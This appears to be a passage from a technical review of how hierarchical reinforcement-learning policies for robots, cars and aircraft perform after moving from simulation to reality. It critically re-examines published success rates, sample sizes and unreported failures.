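Hierarchical policies often score higher than flat ones in these experiments, but the reasons may have little to do with distribution shift. In the furniture tasks, four regularised sub-policies completed 0.90 of the table and a single policy completed 0.21, after the same 200 million training steps. Both started from the usual positions. The sub-policies also had a training advantage because the designers had divided the task for them and could start each one at its own subtask. SPiRL, a hierarchical method that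 had to find its own skills in the data, scored lower than the better single policy, though it trained for only 5 million steps.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) compared hierarchical and flat methods on simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation to separate the possible benefits of hierarchy. They attributed most of the advantage to better exploration during training. Flat policies with exploration methods inspired by hierarchy performed about as well. If exploration is the main benefit, a hierarchy may help a robot find a good policy without making that policy more robust after training.

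The results with moved objects look more favourable to hierarchy. The hierarchical system succeeded in 20 of 40 layouts, while each flat policy succeeded in four. However, the flat policies were already weak. The plain ones finished only 13 of 60 runs from layouts in their own training data, so the moved objects cannot explain most of their failures. The hierarchical system also had 12 or 16 networks per task, four to five times as many training updates in total, and a language model that could observe the scene and try again. Replacing the language model with a fixed order of skills reduced the system's successes from 20 to nine. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from choosing which skill to use and when to repeat it, which a flat policy has no direct way to do.

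Comparisons between variants with the same sub-policies give clearer evidence about the high-level policy. When Jiang and colleagues hid everything except the names of the skills and left all the sub-policies unchanged, successes fell from 20 to 8 with moved objects and from 8 to 2 on new compositions. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to disturbing one level alone. None of them adds sensor noise to one level or attacks it deliberately, for example by altering only the image the high-level policy uses to identify the room.

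A fair comparison would need a hierarchical and a flat policy with the same data, observations, training effort and runtime checks, each tested before and after the shift. If $h$ and $f$ are their accident rates, the effect of hierarchy on the damage done by the shift is

$$(h_{\text{after}}-h_{\text{before}})-(f_{\text{after}}-f_{\text{before}}).$$

A negative value would mean that hierarchy had reduced the damage. None of the experiments described here measures all four rates, so they do not show whether hierarchy makes a policy safer under distribution shift. It could plausibly help or hurt. A hierarchical policy can switch to the storeroom when the workshop floor is waxed, but it can also start the corridor sub-policy from a state that a flat policy, trained on the whole route, would have learned to handle.

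## Trials on physical robots and vehicles

The experiments so far changed one thing at a time in a simulator. Moving a policy to a physical machine introduces everything the simulator left out at once. In *A Multifidelity Sim-to-Real Pipeline for Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Neary, Ellis and colleagues (2023) applied the high-level model from the labyrinth experiments to a Warthog, a four-wheeled unmanned ground robot. The hierarchical policy had to drive the robot around a building to a goal with a probability of at least 0.95.

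### Two simulators and a robot

All training took place in a simulator built with the video game engine Unity, using a model of the test site reconstructed from photographs. It simulates motion faster than real time and gives the sub-policies the robot's exact position and velocity. A second, slower simulator adds Phoenix, the Army Research Laboratory software that runs on the real robot. There, the sub-policies receive position estimates computed from noisy simulated sensors, and messages between sensors, policies and motors no longer arrive in a fixed order. The researchers used this second simulator only for testing, then tested the policies on the robot.

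Each of the ten subtasks is a drive from one location and heading to another, and together they provide a route on each side of the building. A sub-policy may start up to 3 metres and 0.5 radians from its nominal starting position and heading, and must finish within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of its goal. Each goal is also the next subtask's starting point, so the exit set fits inside the next entry set, with a margin of 2 metres in position but only 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in heading.

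Neary and colleagues trained each sub-policy for a million steps, then ran it 100 times in the fast simulator from start states spread evenly over its entry set. The table shows the results for the first route and their products for all six sub-policies run in series.

| | c0 | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | c5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.856 |
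| Printed requirement | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.903 |
| Measured, after more training of c4 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.951 |

The printed requirements multiply to only 0.903, so meeting them would not guarantee the target of 0.95. With the other five at their printed values, c4 would need a success rate of about 0.999 to reach the target, so its printed value of 0.95 may be a misprint. The discrepancy does not affect the outcome, because c4 succeeded in all its rollouts after more training and the product of the success rates rose to 0.951. But one more failure by c1 or c5 would have brought the product below 0.95, and allowing for sampling error, these counts support a lower bound of only about 0.90.

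The robot then completed the route. In the published plot, the paths from four runs on the robot and five in the second simulator are almost indistinguishable. This agreement is better evidence than the four successes alone, because it shows that the simulator predicted both the robot's path and its arrival. It's still weak evidence for a success rate of 0.95, because a robot that failed half the time would complete four runs in a row about 6% of the time.

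### A barricade and a turn on gravel

Neary and colleagues next put a barricade in the robot's path and added the same obstacle to the fast simulator. There, c2's estimated success rate fell to zero, and more training did not raise it. The planning algorithm therefore chose a route around the other side of the building. This route reused c0 and c5 and required four new sub-policies, c6 to c9. The robot completed the new route in five consecutive trials in the second simulator.

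The policy failed on the robot because c8 never reached the heading it needed to complete its turn. Neary and colleagues think the simulated dynamics were wrong, particularly for turning on loose gravel. The second simulator had more realistic software, sensing and timing than the first, but it used the same model of the robot's motion, so running more trials there would have repeated the error.

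The researchers also knew more about the barricade than about the gravel. They had seen the barricade and could add it to the simulator, and the algorithm then found another route by itself. Nobody had measured how the robot turned on gravel, so the algorithm had no data that would lead it to avoid that turn.

To repair the route, they changed the headings that define the entry and exit sets of c8, so that the robot could turn less sharply and less precisely. This also changed where c7 had to finish and where c9 had to start, so they retrained all three sub-policies. The paper's introduction says that only the sub-policy responsible for the failure needed retraining, but the experiment shows that repairing one sub-policy can require retraining its neighbours. Retraining the three was still much less work than retraining the whole route.

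Neary and colleagues report that the repaired policy "consistently completes its task on hardware", but they don't say how many runs they did. They made the turn easier instead of correcting the simulated ground, so success rates from that simulator are still weak evidence of success on any other sharp turn on gravel.

### The racing car in a real hallway

*Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) compared proofs with real driving on an F1/10 car. Each controller was a single, non-hierarchical network that steered the car around a right-angled turn. The results matter here because the later proof for the hierarchical controller relied on a similar LiDAR model.

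Twelve networks took 21 LiDAR distances as input, six trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and six with a newer one, TD3. The verification tool proved that seven of these networks would keep the car at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. The tool ran out of time or crashed on the other five.

Each network then drove the real car in a hallway with the modelled dimensions, ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a looser standard than the 30-centimetre clearance in the proof.

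| Networks | Safe runs, reflections covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, proved safe (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, not proved (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, proved safe (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not proved (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

When the reflections in the hallway were covered, networks with a proof were safe in 91% of runs and those without one in 90%, so the proof did not distinguish good networks from bad ones. These results show that the model was accurate enough there for most networks to work, but they do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the reflections are covered.

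In the unmodified hallway, the two DDPG networks with safety proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs. When a shiny surface reflects a LiDAR ray away, the scanner registers open space in that direction. The proofs held only if every ray returned the correct distance, so they did not cover these scans. The training algorithm made a large difference, with 90% of runs safe for TD3 and 37% for DDPG.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced much of this in simulation by removing five rays at random near the corner. Four of the networks were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs, compared with zero, four, nine and nine of ten runs on the real car. A fault observed on hardware can therefore improve later simulations, although they could not train a network that was robust to the fault.

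*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the reflected rays as apparent gaps in the surroundings. Such gaps could also mislead the later hierarchical controller. Ivanov and colleagues (2021) validated that controller on a simulated car, so their results do not show how often the gaps would mislead it in a real hallway.

### A table-tennis robot with 17 skills

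Few trials have measured the simulation-to-reality gap separately for each sub-policy. D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) did so in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, using a robot arm with 17 sub-policies, 13 for rallies and four for returning serves. A high-level controller chooses one each time the human opponent hits the ball. The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat every beginner, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players and lost every match against the most advanced ones.

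The table tennis controller needs an accurate success rate for each sub-policy, as a safety engineer would, although losing a point is not an accident. D'Ambrosio and colleagues first estimated these rates in simulation, using 28,000 recorded ball states with ten repetitions each. Return rates were typically above 80% in simulation but lower on the real table, where one common failure was hitting the ball just past the edge.

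To correct the estimates, four researchers played against the robot while it chose sub-policies at random, producing 91 to 257 real balls per sub-policy. For each real ball, the team updated the estimates for the 25 most similar simulated balls, giving the real and simulated results equal weight. A gap remained, so the controller also changes its preferences during play based on which sub-policies are returning the ball. With 91 balls, the margin of error for an average return rate near 80% is about eight percentage points, and it is wider for any particular kind of shot.

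The shift at a hand-over also appeared on the physical robot. When the controller switched sub-policies in the middle of a swing, the new sub-policy started from an arm position it had not encountered in training and played badly. The final controller therefore chooses a sub-policy once per ball, and every sub-policy starts from the same pose. D'Ambrosio and colleagues argue that a skill tested on the robot does not need retesting when another skill changes. That is reasonable with a shared starting pose, but a new set of skills could change how opponents return the ball.

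Human opponents also cause distribution shift, so the researchers repeatedly collected new data. Over three months, they alternated between training in simulation and having the robot play against more than 50 people. Seven rounds enlarged the training set from about 2,600 rally balls to 14,200, and performance was still improving at the end.

### Legged robots that choose among gaits

A hierarchical system can also stop the robot when none of its sub-policies looks safe. *VOCALoco* (Wu, Danesh and colleagues, 2025) does this for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D, using separate sub-policies for walking, climbing stairs and descending them. For each sub-policy, a network uses a height map of the nearby ground to predict the probability that the robot will move 1.5 metres within four seconds without its body hitting anything. The system rejects walking if this probability is below 0.95, and climbing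 or descending if it is below 0.925. It then chooses the remaining sub-policy with the lowest predicted energy use, or stops the robot if none remains.

These thresholds apply to short stretches. If each of four consecutive stretches had a success probability of 0.925, the robot would complete all 6 metres only about 73% of the time. The predictions also come from simulated rollouts, so their accuracy on real stairs needs checking.

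Before the hardware trial, Wu and colleagues compared their system with a single policy for rough ground, running 100 simulated rollouts at each step height. On 22.5-centimetre steps, their system either crashed less often or always reached the target. On higher steps it stopped, while the single policy got stuck or crashed.

With the same settings, the real robot then went up and down a staircase with three 12-centimetre steps. No problems were observed when it switched sub-policies, but the number of runs and the success rate were not reported. The trial shows that the height map and the switching worked on the real robot, but the steps were too low to test the rule for stopping.

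During the climb, the robot switched from climbing to walking while its hind legs were still on the last step. The walking sub-policy lifted them clear, but a taller step might have caught them. According to *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space* (2026), switching between discrete sub-policies can fail to account for intermediate states like this one.

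The high-level policy in *MUJICA* (2026), a hierarchical system for robots with wheeled legs, chooses skills using recent measurements from the robot's own body. A tilted camera can't affect its choice, but the robot may detect a step only after touching it. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers themselves assigned a rough-ground policy to stairs and a flat-ground policy to everywhere else. The flat-ground policy climbed stairs at least 90% of the time up to a step height of 7 centimetres, and the rough-ground policy did so up to 23 centimetres.

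Simulated trials can reveal a substantial failure rate before a policy runs on a physical robot. *Motion Priors Reimagined* (2025) tested a two-level policy for a four-legged robot in simulation, with noisy observations and 100 trials on each kind of terrain. The policy succeeded in 95 trials going down a slope, 84 going up stairs and 75 among boxes and high obstacles.

### Air combat in simulation and in flight

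Learned agents have flown real fighter jets, but they may not have included the hierarchical agent that flew simulated ones. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes PHANG-MAN, Lockheed Martin's entry in a 2020 contest between simulated F-16s. The agent's high-level policy switched among three sub-policies. PHANG-MAN beat an expert human pilot 5–0 and finished second in the tournament. The simulator gave it the state of both aircraft without sensor noise.

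In December 2022, learned agents controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16, in flight, with a safety pilot on board to take over if necessary. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the US defence research agency, lists the four organisations that supplied the agents; Lockheed Martin is not among them. It reports no major problems but mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not describe.

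Lockheed Martin (2024) reported later flights in which its own AI controlled an L-29 jet through heading, speed and altitude commands, whereas PHANG-MAN's sub-policies directly operated the simulated aircraft's throttle and flight controls. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes the first time one of the company's AI systems directly controlled the X-62A. That agent practised evading missiles at more than 100 test points, after billions of simulated missions and tests in a detailed F-16 simulator. The company claims robust transfer from simulation but gives no success rate. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says it is unclear whether the team returned to development and training between flights or followed a single path from training to flight. Neither account calls the agent hierarchical, so these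 flights are not evidence about hierarchical policies.

Flight tests of the X-62A have covered some of the gap between simulation and reality. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft did not yet use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. It has since used an infrared sensor to track a live T-38 jet, and Defence Leaders reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights. Calculating a success rate from the 27 completed intercepts would require the number of attempts.

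Perception can also be the hardest part of a flight test. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) tested a non-hierarchical learned policy that could take control only after the interceptor was aligned with its target. The target detector was less reliable than expected, so the researchers projected a virtual target onto the camera image to test the controller separately from the detector. A similar test on a robot with a hierarchical policy could separate errors in choosing a sub-policy from errors in carrying it out.

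*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights in which a runtime safety filter kept the X-62A aircraft within set limits while a human pilot tried to break them. The filter passed all 14 test points in September 2024. It could in principle protect an aircraft from a learned policy's commands, but these flights did not test that.

### Small numbers and missing failures

A few trials are enough to find a common fault, such as the one on the gravel turn, where the robot failed after five simulations without a fault. But a problem that affects one run in 100 has only a 4% chance of appearing in four runs. Even 14 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 81%. This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and representative, which runs on one staircase on one afternoon are not.

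Published trials probably also leave out many failures. Neary and colleagues describe the failed turn, but they do not say how many times the robot attempted it or how many runs followed the repair. Development teams usually treat early failures as bugs to fix, so those runs may never enter the final count. Companies announce successful demonstrations more readily than unsuccessful ones. Safety pilots and operators can also intervene before an accident, and a report that counts only accidents will miss those cases.

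The size of this bias is unknown because nobody can count unpublished runs, but the racing-car study shows how large it could be. If Ivanov and colleagues had published only the runs with reflective surfaces covered, they would have reported that their seven verified networks were safe in 91% of runs. In the unaltered hallway, the same networks were safe in 67% of runs.
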